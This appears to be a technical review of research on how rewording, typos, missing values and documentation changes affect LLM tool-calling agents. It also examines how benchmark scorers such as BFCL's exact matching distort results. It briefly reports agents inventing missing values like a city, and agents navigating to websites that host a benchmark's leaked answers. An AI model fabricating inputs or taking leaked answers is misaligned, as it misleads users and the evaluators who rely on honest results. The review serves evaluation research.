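Replacing every field name with a label like `Object_1` gave rates of 18.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 19.3% for GPT-4o-mini, about the same as for camel case. This suggests that the renamed fields didn't mislead the OpenAI models, even in some cases, because the labels should then have been much worse than camel case.

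Variation between runs, exaggerated by a narrow oracle, therefore probably accounts for most of the 19%, though the published numbers aren't enough to prove it. The trajectories could nearly settle the question. Five perturbations affect only returns, so the first call in each of those runs is made on clean inputs, which gives 5 × 600 = 3,000 such calls per model. If the researchers restarted each run from the beginning, the share of these calls that deviate from the oracle would be a repeat-run baseline for the first call.

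### Comparing the models without the floor

Until someone computes that baseline, the average of the two field-name conversions can stand in for it. Subtracting this average from the other task deviation rates gives a rough estimate of how much each perturbation added, in percentage points:

| Perturbation | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value removed from request | 39 | 32 | 54 | 34 |
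| Wrong data types in documentation | 27 | 29 | 37 | 6 |
| Complicated descriptions of values | 8 | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| Arguments reordered in documentation | 2 | −1 | 13 | 2 |
| Noise added to request | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

For the OpenAI models, differences of up to about 4 points could be chance, so there is no clear sign that noise or reordering affected them.

Subtracting the floor also changes the comparison between models. Xiong and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to perturbations, and the raw rates for the two OpenAI models are high almost everywhere. After the subtraction, however, ToolLLaMA has the largest increase for nine of the ten changes to documentation and requests. It seems to behave very consistently on familiar inputs and to cope worse when they change. This ranking is tentative because the models had different tasks and possibly different settings.

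The low rates for returns may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Adding a prefix to IDs should cause trouble when an agent must pass an ID from one call to the next. In the researchers' example, a call returns a suggestion with the ID "id_123", but the next tool needs "123". Yet task deviation was only about a point higher with the prefix than with the renamed fields for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and less than a point higher for ToolLLaMA. Perhaps the models handled the prefixes well, but it's at least as likely that few of the 600 tasks involved passing on an ID. The researchers don't report how many tasks had a chain of calls.

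Corrupted JSON had a large effect that the failure types don't capture. GPT-4o-mini had its lowest task deviation rate of any perturbation, 13.5%, but also its lowest task accuracy, 56%, compared with about 85% for the renamed fields. One explanation is that the model stopped calling tools after a damaged return. An agent that does this makes no more argument errors, so it can look more reliable on this measure while completing fewer tasks.

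### What removing a value measures

Removing a value, rather than changing the wording, produces the highest failure rates in the study. When "Miami" is removed, for example, the agent should ask for the city or look it up, but the oracle still accepts only the original call. The agent can match that call only by finding the city elsewhere or guessing it correctly.

Qin and colleagues gave the agents in ToolBench two ways to end a task, "Finish with Final Answer" and "Finish by Giving Up", but no function for asking the user a question. An agent could write a question as its final answer, but Xiong and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations, so nobody would have replied. They also don't say how they scored an agent that asked a question instead of making a call.

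The agents often made up a value instead. Only 4 to 11% of the flagged failures after a removal were close to the oracle's text. Inventing a city is a serious fault, and a company would want to know how often its agent does this, but the failure rate also counts reasonable choices. If the tester removes "in the upcoming 7 days" from a question about the humidity in Miami, a forecast for today is a sensible response, but it still deviates from the oracle, which specifies seven days.

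The two standards can give very different results for the same model. With the first value removed from the request, ToolLLaMA had a task deviation rate of 55% but a task accuracy of 94%. Perhaps the grader judged each answer against the shortened request, which a forecast for any city might satisfy.

Removing the first value and removing the last gave almost the same rates, within a point of each other for three of the four models. The position of a value may not matter, or many of the requests may have contained only one value, which would make the two perturbations identical for those requests.

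### Why the failure types don't add up

One run can have several failures, so adding the rates for the five types counts some runs more than once. For GPT-3.5-Turbo with the first value removed, the sum is

$$58.2 + 2.8 + 0.7 + 7.8 + 4.5 = 74.0\%$$

The researchers count each run once in their formula for the failure rate, but they publish only the rates for the separate types of failure, so the share of runs that failed in any way is unknown. It could be from 58.2%, if every run with another type of failure also had a task deviation, to 74.0%, if no run had more than one type of failure.

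Xiong and colleagues report that more than half of the failed runs showed several failure patterns, and they interpret this as one failure leading to another. Task deviation accounts for 72% of the transitions from redundant information, 57% of those from missing information and 54% of those from specification mismatch. But task deviation makes up about 60% of all the failures in their results, so only the figure for redundant information is clearly higher than one would expect if the failures were unrelated. Even in that case, both failures could come from the same misunderstanding of the request.

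### The advice to developers

The researchers' recommendations are sensible, but their experiment supports some much better than others.

Their advice to keep tool documentation complete and accurate has the most support. When they removed the descriptions of required arguments, ToolLLaMA left out needed information in 22% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 15%, compared with about 1% and 5% when they renamed return fields. They also recommend checking data types automatically before each call. This would catch many mismatches, but only if the check uses the types the tool actually accepts. A check based on faulty documentation would approve incorrect calls and block correct ones.

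The study suggests giving users request templates and telling them what the tools need, especially where safety is at stake, because agents invent missing values. It also says that usage examples in the documentation help when a request lacks information. None of the 15 perturbations removed both the examples from the documentation and a value from the request, so the published rates can't confirm this.

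For returns, the paper recommends uniform formats, consistent handling of values that pass between tools, and a length limit that doesn't cut data off in the middle. The results for corrupted JSON support keeping returns intact, but there is little evidence that field naming style matters.

Finally, they recommend clearer error messages, although they didn't test any changes to them. In the Bitcoin case, one error message told the agent to change the `data_type` argument. The agent instead changed the region again, so a model this weak may need more than a clear message.

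## Rewording a request without changing its meaning

Xiong and colleagues removed values from requests and added noise to them, but they did not test rewording that kept the meaning the same. Rewording is the most common change in actual use, since no two users phrase a request identically. Estimates of how much it lowers tool agents' accuracy range from almost nothing to about 17 percentage points. Most of that variation seems to come from differences in what testers let the rewording change and how they scored the tool calls.

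### Nine models on 200 reworded requests

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reported the largest losses. They took 200 single-turn cases from BFCL, had Llama 3.1 70B reword each request, and left the tools unchanged. The relative drops below are recomputed from the published accuracies:

| Model | Original requests | Reworded requests | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 13% |
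| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 17% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5% | 76.5% | 17% (printed as 11%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 8% |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 15% |

The row for Claude 3.5 Haiku is unreliable. Its accuracies are identical to GPT-4o-mini's, including in a third condition with extra tools, and don't match the printed drop. Someone may have copied the wrong row, in which case 11% could be the correct figure.

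Ordinary variation between runs poorly explains these drops. Unlike Xiong and colleagues, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the cases that failed the first time, so chance failures and chance successes should roughly cancel out. The drops are also too large and too uniform to be sampling error. Something about the reworded requests made the scorer reject calls much more often.

### Why "Miami, FL" was wrong

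BFCL's scorer parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name from the arguments and their values. It then checks the function name and looks up each value in a list of accepted ones, without running the call.

The original Miami request contains "Miami,Florida", so an agent that copies the user's wording matches an accepted location and passes. The reworded version is "How will the humidity levels change over the next seven days in Miami,FL?" An agent that copies this wording sends "Miami, FL", which isn't an accepted location, and fails.

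The list fits the original wording, so almost any change to how a value is written makes a mismatch more likely, and many of the rewordings changed how names were written. The list is also too broad in one respect, because it accepts "FL" alone, which is a state, not a city.

This makes it hard to compare the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked eighth of nine on the original requests and second on the reworded ones. It may handle rewordings better than the others, or it may tend to write place names in the forms that BFCL lists.

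### How many of the errors were real?

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70 to 90% of the errors on reworded requests were mismatched argument values. They conclude that most of the failures come from the evaluation method rather than from the agents' sensitivity to rewording.

Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.5% after rewording, so its errors rose from 7 to 35 out of 200. If 70 to 90% of the 35 were value mismatches, about 4 to 11 were other errors, such as calling the wrong function. If every mismatch was a valid value like "Miami, FL", rewording would have had little or no effect, because the model would have made 4 to 11 real errors afterward, compared with at most 7 before.

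But a value mismatch can also be a real error by the agent. In the request about an asset losing 3 percent of its worth each year, for example, the agent might send 0.03 when the tool expects a percentage, which makes the answer badly wrong. The scorer puts this error in the same category as "Miami, FL". The researchers don't report how many mismatches were acceptable values, and the 70 to 90% is a range across their analysis, not a figure for this model.

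The published numbers therefore show only that Llama 3.1 70B made between about 4 and 35 real errors on the reworded requests. The lower end is more plausible, given how many rewordings changed the form of a name, but the study doesn't prove it. To find out, someone would have to read the mismatched calls, or extend the answer key and score both sets of calls again.

### The case that sensitivity is a scoring artifact

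Hua and colleagues make the same argument about language models in general. Suppose a model's true accuracy is $A$, the scorer rejects a share $m$ of its correct answers, and it accepts a share $f$ of its wrong ones. The measured accuracy is

$$A_{measured} = A(1 - m) + (1 - A)f$$

Rewording a request can change $m$ without changing $A$. For instance, with $A = 0.98$ and $f = 0$, raising $m$ from 1.5% to 16% lowers measured accuracy from about 96.5% to about 82%. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost exactly this drop, although the model in this example is as accurate as before.

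In Hua and colleagues' experiments, using a language model as the judge made the ranking of models, as well as their scores, more consistent across prompt templates. On a set of grade-school science questions, the average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order under every template. Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini changed the seven models' average accuracies by less than one point.

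A judge that accepted every answer would also produce perfectly steady scores, so steady scores alone aren't evidence of good scoring. Here the human graders mostly agreed with the judge, so it probably wasn't too lenient.

The results on the hardest science questions give better reasons to doubt that scoring explains the whole effect of rewording. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.15 under conventional scoring and 0.90 under the judge, but the first figure covers four models and the second covers seven. For the same four models, the judge raised the correlation only to 0.50, and the order of similar models still depended a lot on the template.

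The human graders also found that the verdict changed under at least one of 12 templates for 27% of questions. This sounds worse than it is. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of changing the verdict, the share of questions affected would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.026)^{12} \approx 27\%$$

So a model can be quite stable under a typical template and still give a wrong answer under one of many. (The chances won't be independent in practice, since some questions are more fragile than others.)

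Another limitation is that the templates changed only the instructions and answer format around a question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reworded the questions themselves, about 53,000 multiple-choice items. Accuracy fell significantly across 34 models, while their ranking stayed fairly stable. This isn't surprising, because the models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%.

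That study took the model's most probable next token as its answer, which is close to the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. But the answer options and surrounding instructions stayed the same, so there is less reason to expect $m$ to rise, and a real effect of wording seems more likely. The result could still reflect familiarity with the original questions, since all six benchmarks date from 2017 to 2020 and the models may have seen them in training.

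Neither study involved tools, but the scoring argument also applies to tool calls when a parameter has several valid forms, as a location does. It is much weaker for a parameter like `days`, where 7 is the only correct value.

### Five ways to score a call

No scoring method avoids both kinds of error. The table compares five, using illustrative values for the Miami request:

| Method | Verdict on "Miami, FL" | Can wrongly reject | Can wrongly accept |
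|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a list | Rejected | Valid values missing from the list | Wrong values on the list, such as "FL" |
| Match after normalizing | Rejected | Abbreviations and synonyms | Values whose capitals matter, such as file names |
| Text similarity | Probably accepted | Valid values that look different, such as "MIA" | Similar but wrong values, such as "Miami, OK" |
| Model judge | Probably accepted | Valid values that the judge misreads | Values that sound right but that the tool can't use |
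| Executing the call | Accepted if the tool understands it | Correct calls when the service fails or its data change | Wrong calls that happen to have the same result |

Normalizing usually means ignoring capitalization, punctuation and differences in how numbers are written. It would match "miami florida" with "Miami, Florida", but matching "Miami, FL" would also need a rule for state abbreviations.

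Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of what two texts mean. This suits place names better than dates or reservation numbers, because one wrong digit makes the tool call useless but barely changes the text.

A model judge handles both cases better, but it adds its own variation. When Hua and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge its own answers to the grade-school science questions, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, so most of the apparent sensitivity when Gemini was the judge must have come from the judging.

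Executing the call is the most direct test of whether a value works. For a humidity forecast, the tester can send the agent's call and the reference call to a frozen copy of the service and compare the results. BFCL has an execution phase in a simulated environment, but Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor used only the matching phase because they were studying how models construct calls.

Execution-based scoring still requires a correct target. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the state it should be in. An audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong targets and ambiguous instructions, so an agent can do exactly what a customer asked and still fail one of these tasks.

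A reasonable compromise is to start with exact matching and then check only the mismatches by execution, a judge or a person. The tester should do this for both the original and the reworded requests. Otherwise, the more careful scoring would raise only the scores for the reworded requests.

### Rewording with the names held fixed

Zhou and colleagues avoided much of the "Miami, FL" problem by telling GPT-5 mini to paraphrase requests without changing any locations, names, numbers or dates. In a separate condition, each request had two to four typos instead. They tested 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 199 single-turn tasks.

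Their abstract says that changes to what the agent reads cost less than 5% of accuracy. This is an average over four kinds of change, two of which reword the tool documentation and cost almost nothing. The losses for the two changes to requests are quite different, as these results in percentage points show:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typos | Loss from paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 13.1 ± 8.8 | 2.5 ± 9.0 |
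| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 10.1 ± 8.8 | 0.5 ± 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.9% | 9.5 ± 9.0 | 3.0 ± 9.0 |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 9.0 ± 9.0 | 8.5 ± 9.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8% | 3.0 ± 9.5 | 1.5 ± 9.8 |
| Average of all 21 | 66.3% | 7.7 | 2.1 |

Paraphrasing requests lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on average, and no model's loss was clearly different from zero. The largest loss, 8.5 points for o4-mini, may be an overestimate because the most extreme of 21 noisy estimates is usually too high. Typos lowered accuracy more, with every model losing some and 19 of the 21 losing 5 points or more.

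The intervals are wider than they need to be, apparently because they were calculated as if the clean and perturbed tasks were unrelated samples, though they are the same 199 tasks. With typos, o4-mini passed 123 tasks instead of 141. If 24 tasks had changed from pass to fail and 6 from fail to pass, an interval based on those changes would be about ±5 points instead of ±9, and the loss would be clear. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many tasks changed in each direction.

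All 21 models received the same misspelled requests, so a few badly damaged ones would lower every score, and the models' agreement doesn't count as 21 separate confirmations. In one of the 50 typo cases the researchers audited, the hospital appointment for "Jonh", an answer passes only if it uses the corrected names. If this 2% rate held for the whole set, such cases could account for up to 2 of the 7.7 points. The true rate could easily be several times higher, because the estimate rests on one case.

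The scoring could also miss some of the damage, because for 51 of the 199 tasks the rules check the name of the tool but not its arguments. An agent that called the right tool but copied a misspelled value into its arguments would still pass those tasks.

Zhou and colleagues link both kinds of change to real bug reports. In one, a typo in a user's request carried over into the tool name, so the agent called a tool that didn't exist and the software crashed. In another, a request to "summarise the document" went to a search tool instead of the tool meant for whole documents, until the developers edited the tools' descriptions. Both calls would still be wrong under a better scoring method.

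### Casual rewordings of longer tasks

Making a single correct call is fairly easy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks that usually take many steps. The tasks were the 165 validation questions from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that the audit had found to be sound.

GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations, missing words and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the researchers also had the simulated user write its later messages in the same style. The measure is a ratio of accuracies:

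$$R_{prompt} = \min\left(\frac{Acc_{para}}{Acc_0},\ 1\right)$$

Here $Acc_0$ is accuracy on the original wording and $Acc_{para}$ is accuracy on the paraphrases. A value of 0.9 means the agent lost a tenth of its successes. The cap at 1 hides any improvement. It also pulls the average below 1 even for an agent that rewording doesn't affect, because scores that land above 1 by chance are cut to 1, while scores that land below it are left unchanged.

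The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filtering they describe removes formatting errors and very short texts. One of their examples shows why checking the meaning would help. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase says that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris. The answer is the same, but the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

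Prompt robustness varied more between models than robustness to tool faults or changed data formats did. Scores for prompt robustness range from 0.76 to 0.96 in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the study's results and appears to average the two benchmarks. The four most accurate agents, which completed 75 to 80% of tasks, scored between 0.84 and 0.90. The agent with the highest robustness score completed only half of the tasks.

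Rabanser and colleagues found that most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when requests were reworded, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a prompt robustness of 1.000 and an accuracy of 79.5% for the newest OpenAI model in the study. Its predecessor scored lower on both, with 0.872 and 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A weak agent can also get a perfect robustness score. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 1.000 for a model from early 2024 that completed only 20.5% of the tasks.

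### Is GPT-5.2's loss more than chance?

With only 26 tasks, the difference between 0.872 and 1.000 represents only a few runs. The paper describes five runs per task, but the published decimals fit three. If there were three, GPT-5.2 passed 47 of 78 clean runs (60.3%) and 41 of 78 reworded ones, a difference of six runs and a ratio of 41/47 = 0.872.

The same numbers give a repeat-run baseline. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency, which measures how often repeated clean runs of a task agree, was 0.795. With three runs per task, this means that 6 of the 26 tasks had mixed results, with either one or two passes. The usual estimate of the variance for one run of such a task is

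$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The six mixed tasks had 18 runs in total, so the variance of the number of passes is about 18 × 1/3 = 6. If the reworded runs vary as much as the clean ones, the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{6 + 6} \approx 3.5 \text{ runs}$$

A loss of six runs is about 1.7 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a loss at least that large about once in 24 comparisons, and the study compared 15 models. GPT-5.2 may be sensitive to casual wording, but this result is weak evidence of that.

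GAIA has over six times as many tasks, so its larger drops are harder to dismiss as chance. Rabanser and colleagues plausibly suggest that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of calls, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the request can lead to a completely different web search. A τ-bench agent can also ask the simulated user what a fragment means, while a GAIA agent has only the one message.

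Some of the GAIA effect could also come from answers that leaked online. While auditing their setup, the researchers found many cases where the agent went straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers. They blocked the common ones before producing the final results. Any copy they missed would probably help more with the original wording, because an agent can find the copy by searching for the exact text.

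### How the results fit together

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they changed different things:

| Study | What the rewording could change | How the scorer judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor | Wording and the form of names | Values on a fixed list | 7 to 17.5 points lost |
| Zhou and colleagues, paraphrases | Wording only | Rules from five benchmarks | 2.1 points lost on average |
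| Zhou and colleagues, typos | Spelling, occasionally of names | Rules from five benchmarks | 7.7 points lost on average |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Wording, spelling, style and completeness of sentences | Final database state or final answer | 4 to 24% of successes lost |

The contrast between the first two rows is the best evidence that the scorer caused most of the loss on BFCL. Both studies used a language model to paraphrase single-turn requests and fixed rules to score the calls. Most of the loss disappeared when the names stayed fixed. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different models and only 32 of Zhou and colleagues' 199 tasks came from BFCL.

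Scoring can't explain Rabanser and colleagues' results in the same way. A database records only which flight the agent booked, not whether the customer wrote "New York" or "NYC". On GAIA, the scorer compares a short final answer, after some normalization, with a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the user phrased the question, although a paraphrase could still lose an instruction about the answer's format. The results therefore reflect a mixture of real sensitivity, flawed paraphrases and variation between runs, and longer tasks give each of these more chances to change the outcome.

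Broader categories can make the effect of rewording look even larger. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports average success of 97.9% on clean inputs and 77.3% under "user-intent" perturbations. A category with that name can include requests for which the correct call has changed, so rewording alone may not explain the 20.6-point drop.

Careful paraphrasing probably lowers a typical model's score on single calls by a few points at most, and typos lower it somewhat more. To measure this properly, a tester could write two paraphrases of each BFCL request, one that keeps "Miami, Florida" and one that changes it to "Miami, FL", and score the resulting calls by both matching and execution. A loss that appears only with the changed name and only under matching comes from the scorer, whereas one that appears under execution with the name unchanged, and exceeds the repeat-run baseline, comes from the agent.

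## How wording affects whether a tool is called

Rewording a request can change whether an agent calls a tool at all, which tool it calls, and what arguments it sends. The "Miami, FL" problem affected only the arguments. A missed call can do more damage, because the agent then has to answer from memory or leave the task undone.

Scoring only the final answer doesn't distinguish these effects. Suppose the humidity forecast for Miami is 74% and the agent replies "about 65%". It may have guessed without calling a tool, called a tool for current humidity, or requested the forecast for Miami, Oklahoma, and all three runs would get the same score. A guess of 74% would pass even though the agent had no data. The tester needs the trajectory to see what happened.

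*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 tasks that need a tool, and each tool returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to remember. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both called the tool and used its result properly in 79.3% of these tasks. But Qwen skipped the tool more often (19.9% against 15.6%), while Claude more often called it and then ignored the result (4.4% against 0.7%). Soni used one prompt per subject area, so these figures don't measure the effect of rewording.

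### A test that isolates the decision to call

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* that tools increased the effect of wording for many pairs of models. They had predicted that tools would halve it. One might expect a reduction because a program returns the same result however the user phrases the question.

The tests covered six open models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The questions came from five domains: properties of molecules, small networks (graphs), written music, financial tables and mathematics. Each question appeared in five wordings, which changed the text around the question but not the question itself. For example, one molecule template ends with "Answer with the letter of the correct option only" and another with "Reply with a single letter".

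The same questions and wordings then went through several matched conditions. The accuracies below are for the 504 molecule questions, which have four options each:

| Condition | What the model can do | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer immediately | 38 to 52% |
| Reasoning only | Write out its reasoning, then answer | 46 to 57% |
| Tools | Call tools in a text-based loop, then answer | 75 to 100% |
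| Empty tools | Use the same loop, but every tool returns "no information" | 33 to 51% |
| Supplied report | Read the tool's result in the prompt, with no call to make | 98 to 100% |

In the text-based loop, the model writes a line such as `CALL heavy_atom_count()`, and the program adds a line with the result. The researchers also ran three models through the native interface, in which each model uses the tool-calling format it was built for.

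One question asks for the number of heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms in a molecule. Qwen3-8B called the right tool under four of the five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms in prose, ran out of space before making a call, and got the answer wrong. When the prompt already included the tool's result, it answered correctly under all five wordings.

The researchers were interested in comparisons between models, so they measured the spread of each pair. If $D_{ab}(w)$ is the accuracy of model $a$ minus that of model $b$ under wording $w$, the spread is

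$$S_{ab} = \max_w D_{ab}(w) - \min_w D_{ab}(w)$$

If a model leads its rival by 12 points under one wording and trails it by 5 under another, the spread for the pair is 17 points, or 0.17. A wording that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't affect the spread.

For molecules, the median spread was 0.17 with the text-based tool loop and 0.02 with supplied reports. Compared with reasoning only, the tool loop widened the spread in 37 of 60 comparisons (15 pairs of models, with four ways of writing each molecule) and narrowed it in two. Empty tools widened it in only one, so the loop alone did not cause the increase. The spread grew because some wordings led some models to miss useful information.

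### Call frequency and accuracy

Let $c$ be the call frequency, the share of runs in which the agent calls any tool. Let $a_1$ be its accuracy in runs with a call and $a_0$ its accuracy in runs without one. Its overall accuracy is the weighted average

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_0 = a_0 + c(a_1 - a_0)$$

Suppose an agent has $a_1 = 0.98$ and $a_0 = 0.45$. If it calls a tool in 95% of runs, its accuracy is $0.45 + 0.95 \times 0.53 \approx 0.95$. If another wording lowers its call frequency to 55%, its accuracy falls by 21 points to about 0.74, even though it is no worse at using the tool.

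Phi-4's results in molecules fit this pattern. It called a tool in half of its runs and had an accuracy of 75%. Models that called a tool in this domain were right 97 to 100% of the time, so with $a_1 = 0.98$ the identity gives

$$a_0 = \frac{0.75 - 0.50 \times 0.98}{0.50} = 0.52$$

That is also Phi-4's accuracy when it answered directly. Phi-4 scored lowest of the six models with tools, apparently because it rarely called them.

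In practice, $a_1$ and $a_0$ also vary with the wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore split each change in accuracy into a part from call frequency and a part from accuracy within the two groups of runs. With an asterisk for averages over all five wordings, the call-frequency part for wording $w$ is

$$C_w = \tfrac{1}{2}(c_w - c_*)\left[(a^1_w - a^0_w) + (a^1_* - a^0_*)\right]$$

Suppose the average call frequency is $c_* = 0.75$, and average accuracy is $a^1_* = 0.98$ with a call and $a^0_* = 0.45$ without one, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.848. Under one wording, call frequency drops to 0.55 and accuracy without a call drops to 0.40, so overall accuracy is 0.719. The drop in call frequency contributes $\frac{1}{2} \times (-0.20) \times (0.58 + 0.53) = -0.111$, most of the 0.129 loss.

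For each pair of models, the researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the accuracy difference moved together with these call-frequency parts:

$$\text{call share} = \frac{\text{Cov}(D_{ab},\; C_a - C_b)}{\text{Var}(D_{ab})}$$

Across all pairs, the call share was 0.94 in molecules, 0.75 in graphs and 0.57 in music, but under 0.1 in tables and mathematics. In molecules, differences in call frequency account for nearly all the variation between wordings.

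### Why the identity doesn't establish cause

The identity is true by arithmetic for any agent, whatever made its accuracy change. It compares $a_1$ and $a_0$ on different runs, and the agent's tool calls determine which group each run falls in. If an agent called a tool only for easy questions that it would have answered correctly anyway, its $a_1$ would be far above its $a_0$, but the calls would not improve its accuracy.

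A steady call frequency can also hide changes on individual items. On graphs, Mistral Small's call frequency varied by only 6 points between wordings, but the model switched between calling and not calling on 38% of the items.

Experiments that change the call or its result give better evidence. The table shows how far each model's call frequency ranged across the five wordings in molecules, in percentage points, and how many comparisons had a wider spread than with direct answers:

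| Change to the text-based loop | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Comparisons widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the length limit | 41 | 25 | not run | 4 of 4 |
| Half of the results made wrong | 42 | 25 | 23 | 0 of 12 |
| Answer-format instruction removed | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
| Answer without a call refused once | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 of 12 |
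| Second tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |

The row with wrong results is the most informative. Call frequency varied as much as before, but a call now helped little, so $a_1 - a_0$ was small and the extra spread disappeared. This is what we would expect if missed calls caused the original spread. The longer limit changed almost nothing, so most missed calls weren't caused simply by running out of space. The refusal row fits this explanation less well, because Llama's call frequency still varied by 21 points while only one comparison remained wider.

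Variation between runs is also unlikely to explain the wider spreads. When the researchers repeated full sets of runs in molecules, graphs and music, no pair's spread changed by more than about 2 points. The smallest widening they detected in molecules, relative to reasoning only, was 9 points.

### What made calling more stable

The native interface removed the effect in molecules. Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small called a tool in every run under every wording, and the number of widened comparisons among them fell from 10 of 12 to zero. The second tool description did the same for its group by bringing every model's average call frequency to at least 94%. The third description left most of the effect in place, so rewriting the description is not a dependable fix. (Descriptions can also change which tool an agent chooses, which is a separate effect.)

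Removing the instruction about the answer's format made some models call tools much more consistently across wordings. In molecules, graphs and music, the wording that reduced calls most ends with "Respond with only the option letter" or nearly the same words. On graphs, removing such instructions cut the range of Llama 3.1 8B's call frequency across wordings from 69 percentage points to 9. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of runs under that wording and at least 61% under the others, but it always called one when the instruction was removed. The instruction mattered much less for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

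The test design arguably causes some of this effect. An instruction to respond with only a letter could reasonably be read as ruling out a tool call first, especially when a call is just another line of text. But "Answer with the letter of the correct option only" imposes practically the same limit, and Qwen2.5-72B still called a tool in most runs under that wording. Its behavior is therefore inconsistent whether or not such instructions rule out tool calls. The native interface avoids the conflict by separating calls from the written answer, which may be part of why it worked so well.

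Software can also prevent tool calls regardless of wording. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that several open models stopped calling tools when developers required output in a fixed JSON format. The software enforced the format by blocking all other text, including the characters that start a tool call. A tester who sees almost no tool calls should rule out this cause before attributing the result to the model or the request.

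### Where the effect persisted

Native calling was less effective when a tool returned only an intermediate result. In table tasks, for instance, the tool looks up a row or does a calculation, and the model must combine the values. Across wordings, Mistral Small's native call frequency ranged from 28% to 90% in tables, and Qwen3-8B's from 24% to 84% in mathematics. Among the three models with a native interface, four of nine table comparisons remained wider than with reasoning only, down from six. In mathematics, the native interface widened two of three comparisons, while the text-based loop had widened none.

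Call frequency explains little of the spread in these two domains. The wording may instead affect which tool the model calls, what arguments it sends, or what it does with the result. The loop itself also widened the spread in tables. Empty tools widened 32 of 45 comparisons there, compared with 15 for working tools, because several models kept calling the empty tools until they reached the six-call limit.

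A model's size doesn't reliably predict how stable its tool use is when the wording changes. Within the Qwen3 family, the 4B and 8B models changed their call frequency with the wording, while models from 14B up called tools almost regardless of the wording. But Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous generation, had the widest range of call frequencies of all the models.

These results cover open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The clearest ones come from tasks that a single tool answers directly, and the molecule tools take no arguments. Most runs also had step-by-step thinking turned off. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B called a tool in only 12% of molecule runs, compared with 84% with it off, so the results may not carry over to current agents, which usually think before acting and use native interfaces. Five wordings are also too few to generalize from. When the researchers allowed for the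 choice of wordings as well as questions, only 6 of the 37 widened molecule comparisons remained clear.

### Reversals in model rankings

A change in call frequency can change which of two models scores higher. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted a reversal when one model led by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed by more than 5 under another. With tools, 4 of 15 pairs reversed in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics. No pairs reversed when the models answered directly or used only reasoning.

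Someone who picked the best model under one wording and used it under the other four would lose, on average, about 3 points of accuracy in music and less than 1 point elsewhere. These small losses would make sense if the models that change places usually have similar average accuracy. Narrow leads on a leaderboard still warrant caution, since a single wording ranked only 76% of model pairs in music in the same order as the five-wording average.

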